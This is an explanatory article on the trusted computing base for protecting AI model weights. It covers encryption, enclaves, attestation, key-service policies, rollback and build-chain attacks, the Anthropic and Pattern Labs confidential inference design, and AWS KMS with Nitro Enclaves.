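# The trusted computing base of protected AI models: which components must be trusted, and how a hostile operating system or network is excluded

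## What a trusted computing base is and what a protected model needs from it

The trusted computing base of a computer system is the set of components whose failure could break the system's security. It usually includes hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into devices), some ordinary software and a few people. Anything outside the set can crash, contain bugs or be controlled by an attacker without breaking that security. Engineers use the idea to decide which parts of a system need the closest scrutiny, and try to keep the set small.

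The trusted computing base matters for AI because a developer's most valuable asset is a file. It contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's permission. Developers still have to send weights to cloud data centres, customers' servers and sometimes phones. The distribution service that stores the weights and manages access to them runs on machines and networks that the developer may not control. The first step in protecting the model is to identify which of these components could leak the weights if an attacker took them over.

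A component is trusted if the system relies on it, which means it can break the security policy. It is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. An administrator who holds a decryption key and sells it was trusted but not trustworthy. Every trusted component is therefore a liability, and a product with fewer of them is better.

### From the reference monitor to the trusted computing base

In October 1972 the consultancy James P. Anderson & Co. gave the US Air Force a study of how one computer could safely hold information at several levels of secrecy. The study introduced the reference monitor, an abstract mechanism that checks every attempt by a subject (a user, or a program acting for one) to reach an object (a file, a region of memory, a device). The US Department of Defense (1985) based its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, on Anderson's three requirements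 for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, every access must pass through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Someone who can alter the monitor can make it approve anything, someone who can bypass it doesn't need to alter it, and a monitor too large to examine may contain unnoticed flaws. The US government's catalogue of security controls still lists the three requirements, in the entry CSF Tools reprints as *AC-25*, but none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes that entry, not even the one for high-impact systems.

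*Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a specification written at the research contractor MITRE, used the new term for "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". It also explained how a machine could check every access efficiently. Each program sees memory as a set of segments. For each segment, a hardware register holds the starting address, length and permitted kinds of access, and the hardware stops any instruction that breaks those limits. The software part of the base only has to fill in the registers correctly. Nibaldi advised designers to keep any operation without a security purpose out of the base, and warned that untrusted software running in the same privileged region could subvert the controls.

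The Department of Defense widened the definition to cover all of a system's protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software. It added that the base can enforce a policy only if administrators enter the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. Security therefore also depends on those administrators. For a protected model, the equivalent parameter is the list of who may have the key.

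*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the base more loosely as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave harmlessly. This definition can include components that a list of protection mechanisms would omit. For example, a graphics driver that runs with full privileges is not a protection mechanism, but a bug in it can expose everything in memory. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI also defines the base by consequences in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), as whatever could endanger the whole system through a bug.

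Lampson and colleagues also made the argument that model distribution relies on. If a message is digitally signed, a reader can fetch it from any untrusted place and still know who signed it, so the storage that held the message and the channel that delivered it are outside the base. They added that an untrusted component can still cause trouble when it fails, so the system should be "fail-secure", meaning that a failure may deny access the system should have granted but must never grant access it should have denied.

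### Why size matters

For decades the operating system was the largest component of the trusted computing base. Every other program runs on top of it and so cannot go around it, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), the English version of a 2012 survey. The operating system therefore meets Anderson's second requirement almost automatically, but it does badly on the third. *A Trusted Open Platform*, an account of a Microsoft security design from the early 2000s, says a mass-market operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, many of them in device drivers, where a single error can disable access control. By contrast, the first operating-system kernel to have its code verified directly had about 300 lines of machine code, according to Hashimoto and colleagues.

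A smaller base has fewer components that can fail. As an invented example, suppose that a base has five components, each with an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year. The base fails if any one of them fails, so its chance of failing that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With three components, the chance would be 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

Real failures are not independent, since one flaw in a shared library might compromise all five components at once. If their failures always coincided, the base would fail only 2% of the time, and if they never coincided, it would fail 10% of the time. The 9.6% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case for a base in which every part must hold. Assuming independence is far too optimistic for layers that back each other up, where the attacker has to break both. Two independent layers that each fail 2% of the time would fail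 together 0.04% of the time, but two that depend on the same processor could fail together nearly 2% of the time. Attackers also choose which component to attack, so removing a strong component from the base while leaving a weak one in place gains very little.

### From 140 gigabytes to 32 bytes

Data can be at rest in storage, in transit over a network, or in use in a processor, and a model's weights pass through all three states. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes hardware protection, starts from this division.

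A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a 2-byte number, has 140 GB of weights. Before uploading the weights, the developer encrypts them with a random 32-byte data key. A thief who copies the encrypted file from storage, or records it crossing a network, cannot read the weights without the key. The developer therefore no longer has to guard every disk, backup and cable on the route, but must still guard the 32-byte key and the decrypted weights wherever the model runs.

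This also makes the "every access" requirement much easier to meet. Only uses of the key need checking, not reads of the encrypted file, because the file is useless without the key.

An encryption key is easier to leak unnoticed than the model it protects. At one gigabit per second, sending a 140 GB model out of a building takes about 19 minutes, and someone watching the traffic may notice. A 32-byte key fits in a single network packet or on a slip of paper. Once the key leaks, anyone with a copy of the encrypted file can decrypt the model, and re-encrypting the original under a new key does not protect copies already taken.

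Weights are harder to protect in use because a processor has to multiply their actual values, so at some point they exist decrypted in memory. ANSSI points out that on an ordinary cloud server the provider can read that memory without restriction. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data that stays encrypted, would remove this exposure. But the Confidential Computing Consortium rates its computing speed as low, compared with high for unprotected hardware, and notes that by itself it cannot ensure that the machine performed the right operations. Designers of protected models have mostly turned to hardware instead.

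### Enclaves, measurement, attestation and key services

An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware hides from the host, meaning the machine's operating system, administrators and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The Confidential Computing Consortium requires that outsiders be unable to read or change the data inside, or to change the code. According to ANSSI, the memory chips hold only encrypted data. The processor decrypts it with a key specific to the running workload, computes on it internally, and encrypts the results before writing them back. Security depends on the layers underneath, so the operating system can be left out of the trusted computing base only if the protection starts in the hardware.

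Intel's SGX enclaves protect part of one program, which keeps the trusted computing base small but forces developers to restructure their software. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Existing programs run in it unchanged, but the base again includes an operating system, though the customer can now choose it. ANSSI warns that cloud providers often insert their own start-up firmware into these machines as well, which makes the boundary of the base less clear.

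A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into an enclave, a short string that changes if even one bit of the software changes. Microsoft's designers used such hashes as program identities, so that one exact program could open a data file but a virus-infected version of it could not. Because legitimate updates also change the hash, their design let an old kernel pass its secrets to a successor named in a signed statement. The designers also found that the hash of an interpreter reveals little, because the script it runs determines what it does, so the measurement has to cover both. A measurement establishes which software is running, but people have to read that software to find out whether it leaks data.

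Attestation lets a remote party check the measurement. The processor signs a report of the measurement with a key held in its hardware, and the recipient checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at the manufacturer. In IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises it, and a Relying Party decides what to do with the result. An attacker could replay an old report from a machine that has since been compromised. The usual defence, described in IETF's draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), is a nonce, a value supplied for one check that the Evidence must contain. A report can also include a session key, so that the recipient can send secrets directly into the enclave over an encrypted connection. The recipient must trust the manufacturer and the secrecy of the private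 keys in its chips, because anyone who obtains those keys can sign reports for enclaves that do not exist.

A key service holds keys and releases or uses them under a policy. It typically keeps a wrapping key that encrypts the data keys, so an encrypted data key can be sent with the encrypted weights. It releases a model's key only to enclaves running software whose measurements are listed in its release policy. Hardware can also tie a key to one machine, but ANSSI expects release by a third party after attestation to be more common in the cloud, where workloads move between machines. Release after attestation suits weights well because a processor needs an enclave's first code in unencrypted form. The developer launches the enclave with nothing secret inside and delivers the key afterwards.

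### Four properties, four different bases

Asking whether a component is trusted makes sense only with a property in mind. Nibaldi already separated policies about viewing information from policies about changing it. For a model's weights, four properties matter:

- Secrecy: nobody obtains the weights without permission.
- Integrity: nobody alters them unnoticed.
- Freshness: a machine that loads the model gets the current version and not an older one.
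- Availability: authorised machines can get the model when they need it.

In the design considered here, the developer signs the encrypted weights, the enclave checks the signature, and the key service gives keys only to attested enclaves and never for retired versions. The table shows whether an attacker who controls a component can break each property.

| Component | Secrecy | Integrity | Freshness | Availability |
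|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | No | No | No | Yes |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | No | No | No | Yes |
| Developer's signing key | No | Yes | No | No |
| Key service | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enclave hardware and the software inside | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Which components belong to the trusted computing base depends on the design. If the key service doesn't check versions, the storage must be trusted to supply the current weights, because last year's weights still carry a valid signature and an attacker who controls the storage can substitute them. Security engineers call this rollback. Rolling back the enclave's own software also threatens secrecy, since an old release may contain a leak that the developer has since fixed. The Confidential Computing Consortium treats rollback as a grey area that some hardware vendors cover and others do not.

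Even with the version check, a hostile host can keep an enclave running on retired weights by blocking notice of the change. Lampson and colleagues addressed the same problem for withdrawn credentials by giving each credential a limited lifetime, after which the holder must refresh it from the source. A short lifetime limits the damage but makes the system depend more on the source being reachable.

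Availability has the largest trusted computing base of the four, and most designs do not guarantee it. Nibaldi's example policies do not specifically address denial of service, and the Consortium puts it outside the scope of enclaves. This tradeoff is reasonable for theft protection, because an outage is temporary and nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights.

### Who the adversaries are

An outside thief has to break in, perhaps through a stolen password or a flaw in a server. Encryption at rest and in transit provides most of the protection, because the machines that are easiest to reach hold only encrypted files. A thief may also rent space on the same physical server as the model. ANSSI considers ordinary virtual machines adequate against this threat in principle and recommends confidential ones as an extra layer.

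A cloud operator controls the host and may also have physical access to the hardware. Enclaves exist largely to protect against such an operator, but sources differ on how well they do so. The Consortium includes basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the connections between chips, among the threats that enclaves should address. ANSSI notes that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets, and concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers facing that threat to choose a provider they can trust or to use their own hardware with physical protection. ANSSI's assessment is the safer guide for a model worth stealing, because a buyer can hold vendors only to the protections they promise.

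A customer who runs the model on its own servers has the same powers as a cloud operator, along with unlimited time and a lawful reason to have the machine. Enclaves mostly protect a tenant's data from the owner of the computer. Here the customer is the owner, the developer is the tenant, and the weights are the data.

An employee of the developer who can edit the release policy may be able to steal the weights without attacking the system. The employee can add the measurement of a program that writes the weights to disk. The hardware will attest that program correctly, and the key service will release the key to it. Requiring two people to approve each change means a thief needs an accomplice or a way to deceive the second reviewer, but both reviewers and the software that counts their approvals remain in the trusted computing base.

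## Which parts of a distribution service must be trusted: the Anthropic and Pattern Labs reference design

A developer that distributes a model has to decide which parts of the distribution service could leak it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, works through that decision for a model running on somebody else's computers and presents a reference design for others to build from. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. In the accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic described its own system as early research and declined to predict which features would come out of it.

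Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls the network, the cloud storage buckets that hold the encrypted weights, and every machine the system uses, including the one that runs the enclave. The developer, the cloud provider and the customers also treat one another as possible thieves.

### From encrypted file to running model

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the description of the model's architecture, with a data key.
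2. The key service encrypts the data key with a wrapping key that never leaves the key service.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key to ordinary cloud storage.
4. An untrusted host launches the enclave, fetches the files and passes them in. The enclave's only link to the outside world is a tunnel to programs on the host, which forward its traffic.
5. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one in its protected memory. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the enclave's measurement and the fresh public key.
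6. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service, by way of the host, and sends the document and the wrapped data key.
7. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with its release policy. If both checks pass, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the enclave's public key and sends it back.
8. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

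The public key in step 5 must be inside the signed document. If the enclave sent it separately, the host could substitute its own public key when forwarding a genuine document, and the key service would encrypt the data key to that key. With the public key inside the document, any substitution invalidates the hardware's signature.

A host could also save an old document and present it again. The key service would then encrypt the data key to the old public key, whose matching private key existed only in the memory of an enclave that has since shut down, so the attack works only if the attacker broke into that earlier enclave and took its private key. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft on attesting cloud workloads, includes this case, and its remedy is again a nonce.

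The enclave needs random numbers from the processor itself to keep its private key secret. Virtual machines often take some of their randomness from the host, and MITRE counts sources of randomness among the things a hostile host may tamper with. A host that knew all the random numbers used to generate the private key could recompute the key and decrypt the reply in step 7.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call interception of the connection to the key service potentially devastating. An interceptor can't read the data key, because the key service has encrypted it with the enclave's public key. But anyone can encrypt with that public key, so an attacker posing as the key service could send the enclave a different data key, along with weights encrypted under it. The enclave would then run the attacker's model on customers' prompts. To prevent this, the enclave must check the key service's certificate,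 and it should also check the developer's signature on the weights.

In step 1, model weights can be too large for one key to protect safely. The widely used cipher AES-GCM combines the key with a number that must never repeat under that key, because a repeat can expose the data. Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Hazel*, their design for encrypted data-centre storage, that if software picks a new random number for every 16-byte block, one key can safely protect about 64 GB, less than half of a 140 GB model. Using one number for each 4,096-byte chunk raises the limit to about 16 TB, and counting upwards instead of picking at random removes the limit for practical purposes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting many models, or many copies of one model, with a single key.

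### What a hostile component could do

A distribution service decides who may download the encrypted file and who may have the key. The table lists these decisions separately because a hostile decision would have very different consequences in each case.

| Component | What an attacker in control could do | What stops it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Read, alter, swap or delete the files | Encryption; the developer's signature on the weights | Rollback to an older signed version; deletion; the file's size |
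| Access control over downloads | Give the encrypted file to anyone, or refuse it to a paying customer | Encryption, since the file is useless without the key | Refusal; copies that a thief keeps for later decryption |
| Access control over keys | Release the data key to a program that copies the weights | Nothing in the eight steps | Theft of the model |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Launch a different program, read the enclave's memory, replay old documents, send malformed data | The measurement check; hardware memory protection; the fresh public key | Shutdown; bugs in the enclave's handling of input; side channels |
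| Network | Record, alter, reroute or drop traffic | The encrypted connection; the certificate check | Dropped traffic; the size and timing of messages |

In the reference design, the host's programs launch the enclave and check that it is valid. A hostile host would skip this check, so protection of the weights depends on the key service's comparison in step 7. The release policy must also refuse any enclave started in debug mode, because debug mode lets an attacker on the host inspect the enclave.

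The host also controls everything the enclave reads, including model files, network packets and answers to address lookups, and code inside the enclave has to interpret this input. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list bugs in that code, including the parts that communicate with the key service, as ways to take over the enclave. Such a bug can give an attacker the decrypted weights even if the hardware and cryptography have no flaws. The host is outside the trusted computing base only if the enclave treats all input from it as hostile.

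The host can still shut the enclave down, since enclaves don't protect availability. Encryption also doesn't hide the size of a file or the timing of messages. Someone who sees an enclave load 140 GB can guess that the model has about 70 billion two-byte parameters, which matters a little because the developer also wants to keep the architecture secret. Padding the file would hide its exact size but require more storage and loading time.

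Anthropic's own system had a larger trusted computing base than the reference design. In June 2025 the features for sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an AI accelerator were not well established. Anthropic therefore put a small loader in a separate virtual machine and left the rest of the inference server on the untrusted side. It relied on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor that kept the two sides apart, so a hostile hypervisor could read the weights. The table's entry for the hypervisor holds only where the hardware extends its protection to the accelerator.

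### The case for the split

Encryption keeps the weights secret, which operating systems and networks used to do by controlling access. Attestation also replaces the operating system in verifying the identity of a program that requests a secret. The developer can therefore remove millions of lines of third-party code from the trusted computing base without weakening secrecy, as long as the hardware and ciphers are secure.

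Access control has to stay in the trusted computing base because encryption can't replace decisions about who should receive the model. Someone has to decide whether a customer has paid, whether a contract has ended, and whether a new version of the enclave program is fit to receive the key, and a machine has to enforce those decisions. If a developer instead encrypted the data key directly to each approved customer's public key, they would have to decide who gets access at the time of encryption and couldn't revoke it later, since a customer who leaves would still have a working key.

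The part that must still be trusted can be short. Step 7 consists of checking a signature, comparing a hash with a list, rejecting debug mode and unwrapping 32 bytes. A few engineers can read a program like that in full, which nobody can do with an operating system. It also runs only when a model loads, so the developer can log every use and investigate unusual ones. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until somebody needs to load the weights. This gives a thief less time to try a stolen credential, but a server that restarts while the service is offline has to wait to load the model.

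Storage does not have to be trusted for secrecy, since the reference design holds up even when attackers control the buckets. It does have to be trusted to have the file available when a machine requests it and to supply the current version. Availability is easy to arrange because encrypted weights can be stored anywhere, so the developer can keep copies with several providers and use whichever one responds. Extra copies don't prevent rollback, in which a machine receives an older version of the file.

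### Rollback and counters

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that authenticated encryption, which detects any change to the data, does not detect rollback. Suppose the developer finds that version 3 of a model gives dangerous answers to some questions, and publishes version 4 to fix it. An attacker who controls the bucket keeps serving the version 3 weights and their wrapped key. The enclave's measurement is on the list, the signature is valid and the key unwraps, so all eight steps succeed.

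The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in secure hardware that can only go up. In the method Burke and colleagues describe, a program hashes each object it protects, then hashes those hashes into a single digest. It signs the digest together with the current counter value, and the signed record can sit in untrusted storage. When the program reads the data back, it checks the signature, the digest and whether the counter value in the record equals the one in the hardware. Each update raises the counter, so an old record no longer matches.

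Weights are easier to protect than a database, because the developer writes them once and enclaves only read them. The enclave doesn't have to hash all 140 GB before it starts, because the developer can build a Merkle tree, in which each block of the file has a hash, each group of hashes has its own hash, and so on up to a single root. With 4,096-byte blocks and groups of 16, the file has about 34 million blocks and the tree has seven levels above them. The enclave can check each block as it arrives against a signed 32-byte root. Only a short signed statement giving the current version number and its root has to be kept up to date. Chrapek and colleagues address a much harder problem, in which many machines write to shared drives of up to a petabyte. In their best results, protection against rollback and tampering reduces performance by only 1–2%.

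The system still needs a record that the current version is 4. The key service is the natural place to keep it, since every enclave has to contact that service anyway. If each version has its own wrapping key, the developer can disable the one for version 3, and any enclave that doesn't already have the data key can no longer read the old file.

This moves the problem into the key service's own records, where rollback is more dangerous. Suppose the developer finds a security hole in an enclave program and deletes the program's measurement from the release policy. If an attacker can restore an older copy of the policy, the key service will again release the data key to the flawed program, which the attacker can launch and exploit to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. It also works without rollback if the developer forgets to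 remove the old measurement.

*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a key and policy service that guards its database against being replaced with an older copy. It relies on a counter in Intel's SGX platform that allows at most 20 increments a second and wears out with use, so PALÆMON raises the counter once per run rather than at every update. Suppose the database and the counter both stand at 7. The service starts, confirms that they match, and raises the counter to 8 before it accepts any request. When it shuts down properly, it saves the database as version 8. If an attacker later supplies the version 7 copy, the service detects the mismatch and exits. A second copy of the service started alongside the first fails the same check.

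A crash also leaves the database at 7 and the counter at 8, so PALÆMON treats every crash as an attack. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that an enclave can't tell a rollback from a server failure between raising the counter and saving the data. Protocols that save both together can avoid this, but they are complex. The counter is also tied to one server, so moving the service to another machine requires help from a trusted party.

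Freshness is harder to guarantee on newer hardware. Burke and colleagues note that early versions of SGX included trusted counters, but Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not. Designers have to add a security chip known as a trusted platform module (TPM), a dedicated key-storage device or a separate counter service, and whichever they add becomes part of the trusted base for freshness. According to ANSSI, the TPM in a cloud virtual machine is usually a virtual one that the customer doesn't control, so keeping a counter there puts the provider back into the trusted base.

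If version 4 turns out to be worse than version 3, the developer will want to roll back, but a version counter that only goes up seems to prevent this. For a single file, the developer can sign the old weights again as version 5. Releases made of many parts need more than this, and Burke and colleagues built a service called REBOUND that authorises each return to an old state and records who ordered it and why. They also warn that an administrator who picks an old version from a list in untrusted storage may be looking at an outdated list, which still offers a version the developer has since banned. The list of permitted versions therefore needs the same protection as the current version number.

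The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, describes related attacks on software updaters. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the same outdated files so that the client never learns of newer ones. In a fast-forward attack, the attacker raises the recorded version number so far that every genuine update looks like a rollback. An expiry date on the signed statement lets the client detect a freeze. To prevent a fast-forward attack, the developer has to protect the version number as carefully as the weights, because an attacker who can set it to the maximum can block every later release.

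### Access control also runs on an operating system

A developer can trust a service's access control while distrusting its operating system only if a barrier separates the two. If they share a machine without one, whoever controls the operating system can read the wrapping key from the access-control program's memory, or change the instruction that refuses a request into one that grants it. They can also tamper with the storage software, but that can only leave files old or missing.

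Separate hardware can be that barrier. The key service runs on one machine with its own administrators, and the model runs on another. The operating system on the model's machine is then distrusted, while the key service's operating system is fully part of the trusted computing base. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an option like this, in which the model's owner controls the key service's machine. The owner then has to build the service, protect its keys, write correct attestation checks and secure a connection that may cross the public internet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic rate several of these tasks as hard engineering. MITRE simply assumes that the component checking the attestations runs in a secure environment.

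An attacker can take over both the key service and the host, even if they run on separate machines, by compromising an identity system that both sets of administrators log in through or a deployment system that updates both machines. To check for shared access, the developer can list every account that could change the code on each machine, including accounts that can reset someone else's password. If any account is on both lists, the two machines are not really separate.

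Running the key service in an enclave is another possible barrier, because it keeps the machine's operating system away from the wrapping key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the think tank RAND's recommendations as effectively requiring this for models that need its two highest levels of security. They note that this is difficult because some virtual-machine enclaves have no persistent storage and no reproducible source of confidential random numbers, so the service may have to run permanently and keep its keys in encrypted memory. Somebody also has to check the key service's measurement before giving it any keys, and its records need the protection against rollback described above. The C8s cluster design, for example, requires the distribution service to prove what code it is running.

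Cryptography can also enforce the rule without relying on the online service. For example, the developer could keep the wrapping key on an offline machine. For each new enclave, an employee would carry the attestation document to that machine, check it there, and carry back the data key encrypted to the enclave's public key. The online service would only deliver the encrypted key, so an attacker who took over the service could withhold keys but not issue them. This would take a lot of labour, since a fleet of servers that restart often would need constant approvals. The developer would probably respond by automating the offline machine, which would turn it back into an online key service.

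Without any of these barriers, the split relies on the assumption that nobody has attacked the access-control machine. ANSSI warns cloud customers who skip this step that once the provider's own services, such as access management or key management, process their data, the trusted computing base is effectively the provider's "entire environment" and most of the advantage of enclaves disappears. Some providers offer "confidential" versions of these services that supposedly run in enclaves, but customers can never meaningfully attest them, so ANSSI advises as much caution as with the ordinary versions.

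For weights, that rule should cover the services that decide whether to release keys, but extending it to storage would be too strict, since the provider cannot read encrypted files. The most important choices in the design are therefore where the key service runs and who can edit its policy. Anthropic reached much the same view of its own system, in which the key server ultimately determines whether an environment counts as trusted. The company is also exploring having other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. If releasing a data key required two such servers, a thief would have to compromise both.

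### The enclave's code and the machines that build it

A matching measurement doesn't show that an enclave program is safe, so the trusted computing base includes the engineers who write the program, the suppliers of its libraries, and the machines that compile and package it.

An attacker who gets into the build server could make it add code that copies decrypted weights into the enclave's outgoing traffic. Reviewers would find nothing, because the source code would be unchanged. The developer would then measure the compromised program and unknowingly add its measurement to the release policy. Attestation would correctly identify the program, and the key service would follow the policy and release the decryption key to an enclave that leaks the weights.

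Attackers have already done this to other software. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, they compromised the company's build server and inserted code into updates for its network-management product, which went to customers in industry and government. Hugenroth, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2025) note in *Attestable builds* that the source repository showed no change, and only forensic work on the build machines revealed the insertion. In 2024, an attacker hid malicious code in the release package of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The harmful file was not in the public repository, where reviewers would have looked.

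The build stage also brings back components that the design excludes at run time. Encryption keeps the network out of the trusted computing base while the enclave is running, but a build machine that downloads its compiler over an unprotected connection must trust the network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that tools for building SGX enclaves came from the vendor's website over unencrypted HTTP. They recommend starting from an empty container image (the package that holds a program and its files), adding only the libraries the program needs, and auditing those.

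Anthropic's own loader shows how the trusted computing base can grow in less visible ways. The loader accepts any program signed by the company's continuous-integration server, which automatically builds and tests new code and signs only code that several engineers have reviewed. This lets Anthropic update the software that drives the accelerators without changing the loader. But the loader's measurement stays the same whichever signed program it runs. If the loader's limits don't stop a malicious program from sending out weights, whoever controls the signing server can steal them without changing the release policy.

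Reproducible builds are the best-known answer to a compromised build machine. Engineers remove everything that makes two builds of the same source differ, such as timestamps, file order and the name of the build folder, so that the output is identical to the last bit wherever they run the build. Independent parties then compile the source on their own machines and compare hashes, and a mismatch exposes tampering. For an enclave, every stage must be reproducible, because a difference at any stage invalidates the comparison. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the stages as compiling the program, building the container image, and packaging the enclave or signing its measurements.

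A developer can use reproducible builds even if it never publishes the source. Two teams with separate machines build the enclave program, and the developer adds the measurement to the release policy only if both teams get the same one. A thief then has to corrupt both machines in the same way. The protection fails if both teams use the same poisoned compiler, because they will produce the same poisoned program. It also fails if nobody runs the second build, and Hugenroth and colleagues stress that reproducible builds help in practice only when independent builders keep checking. A cloud provider or customer who wants the same assurance needs access to the source.

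Making builds reproducible takes a lot of work. The Debian Linux project took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that were not reproducible fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. An enclave program is far smaller than Debian, but it may include a Linux kernel and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, and a single component that builds differently each time makes the comparison fail. When a reproducible build isn't available, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using binary-analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source.

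Hugenroth and colleagues propose building inside an enclave instead. The enclave downloads the source and records its hash before the build starts. It runs the build in a sandbox, because build scripts are untrusted code that might otherwise alter the record. The hardware then signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program. In their tests, this added 42 seconds to start-up and made builds about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. It handled projects as complex as the Clang compiler without changes to the projects' source code.

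Attested builds replace trust in the build machine's operators with trust in the hardware manufacturer. If the same make of processor protects both the build and the running model, someone who steals an attestation key could forge evidence for both, so attested builds protect an enclave program less than they seem to. The build enclave also needs a trustworthy measurement. Arko and Asad (2026) handle this in *Kettle*, an attested build system from their company Confidential.ai, by making the build tool itself reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm the measurement. A developer then has to make only one small tool reproducible, not the whole machine-learning stack.

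None of these methods shows that the source code is safe. A reproducible build reproduces any security hole in the source, and Arko and Asad state that attestation proves where a program came from, not what it is meant to do. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes that an enclave run security checks on the source and sign the results, so that outsiders can rely on an audit of code they can't see. But a company could run many audits and show only the flattering ones, and a clean result from an automated tool doesn't rule out bugs the tool can't find.

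Anthropic is considering limiting how fast the servers that hold decrypted weights can send data out, in case bad code gets in. At 10 megabits a second, copying a 140 GB model would take about 31 hours, long enough for someone to notice. An attacker who controls the loader could bypass a limit set there. Setting the limit in the data centre's network equipment would avoid this, but the limit would then depend on the network's administrators, whom the design otherwise leaves out of the trusted computing base.

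## Trusting a cloud provider's access control: AWS key management and Nitro Enclaves

The reference design needs a key service, and a developer who already rents cloud servers will usually pick the one its provider sells. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), S3 stores the encrypted weights, the Key Management Service (KMS) holds the wrapping key, and a Nitro Enclave runs the code that decrypts and loads the model. AWS also operates the hypervisor and the identity system that authenticates administrators. The developer no longer has to trust the operating system running alongside the enclave, but depends heavily on AWS's access control.

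### The parent instance and its enclave

To create an enclave, the customer gives up some of the processor cores and memory of an instance, which is a rented virtual machine. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor assigns them to a second virtual machine with its own kernel, and AWS calls the original the parent instance. According to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, the parent's programs, users and kernel cannot reach the enclave's cores or memory. The enclave has no permanent storage, no network connection and no way to log in, and AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* adds that it shuts down whenever its parent does.

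The enclave can communicate only through vsock, a local connection to its parent instance. A program on the parent fetches the encrypted weights from S3 and passes them to the enclave. Requests to KMS also go through a proxy on the parent, but the session is encrypted between KMS and the enclave, so the parent cannot read it, according to AWS.

The hypervisor isolates each Nitro Enclave and, according to AWS, also produces the signed attestation document, so it must be fully trusted. In AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, by contrast, the processor hides a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. A Nitro Enclave protects the weights from the customer's own administrators and from anyone who breaks into the parent instance, but protection from AWS depends on how AWS built and runs the hypervisor.

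### A key policy in plain words

Every KMS key has exactly one key policy. AWS states that nobody, not even the account's root user, can use a key unless a policy or a grant (a separate permission attached to the key) allows it. For one model, a short policy might read:

1. The parent instance's role may ask KMS to decrypt with this key, but only if the request carries a valid attestation document with image measurement M.
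2. The publishing team may encrypt data keys with this key.
3. Two named security engineers may change this policy.

M is a hash of the whole enclave image. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* confirms that KMS compares it with the value in the signed document and refuses any request that lacks a valid document. A policy can also check other measurements, which AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* says include the parent instance's identity and the certificate that signed the image. Enclaves started in debug mode report all-zero measurements, so a policy that names the real M refuses them. If an engineer puts the zeros into the policy during testing and forgets to remove them, KMS will release the key to any debug enclave started under the parent's role.

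The first rule does not protect the key if another rule allows decryption without attestation, because KMS accepts a request when any one permission allows it and none denies it. AWS's default key policy makes this possible. It includes a statement that, according to cloudonaut's *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, delegates authorisation entirely to the account's general permission system, so an account administrator can give somebody decryption rights without changing the key policy. The cloud-auditing tool Prowler has a check, *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, that rates any permission to decrypt without attestation on an enclave's key as a high-severity fault, since a compromised parent with that permission could use the key directly. The developer can prevent this by adding a fourth rule that denies decryption to everyone whose request lacks measurement M, because a denial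 overrides every permission.

An AWS tutorial on running medical models shows how easily the details of access control can go wrong. It encrypts Google's 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model, stores it in S3 and runs it in a Nitro Enclave. AWS says the project is a demonstration and is not fit for production. The enclave runs in debug mode, so a key policy that requires its real measurement would deny it the key, and a policy loose enough to accept it would not protect the weights from the parent instance. The tutorial also gives the parent every S3 permission on the bucket that holds the model, so an intruder on the parent could delete or replace the encrypted weights. For production, AWS advises putting the model's owner and its user in separate accounts, which stops the user's administrators from editing the owner's key policy.

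### Nitro Enclaves and accelerators

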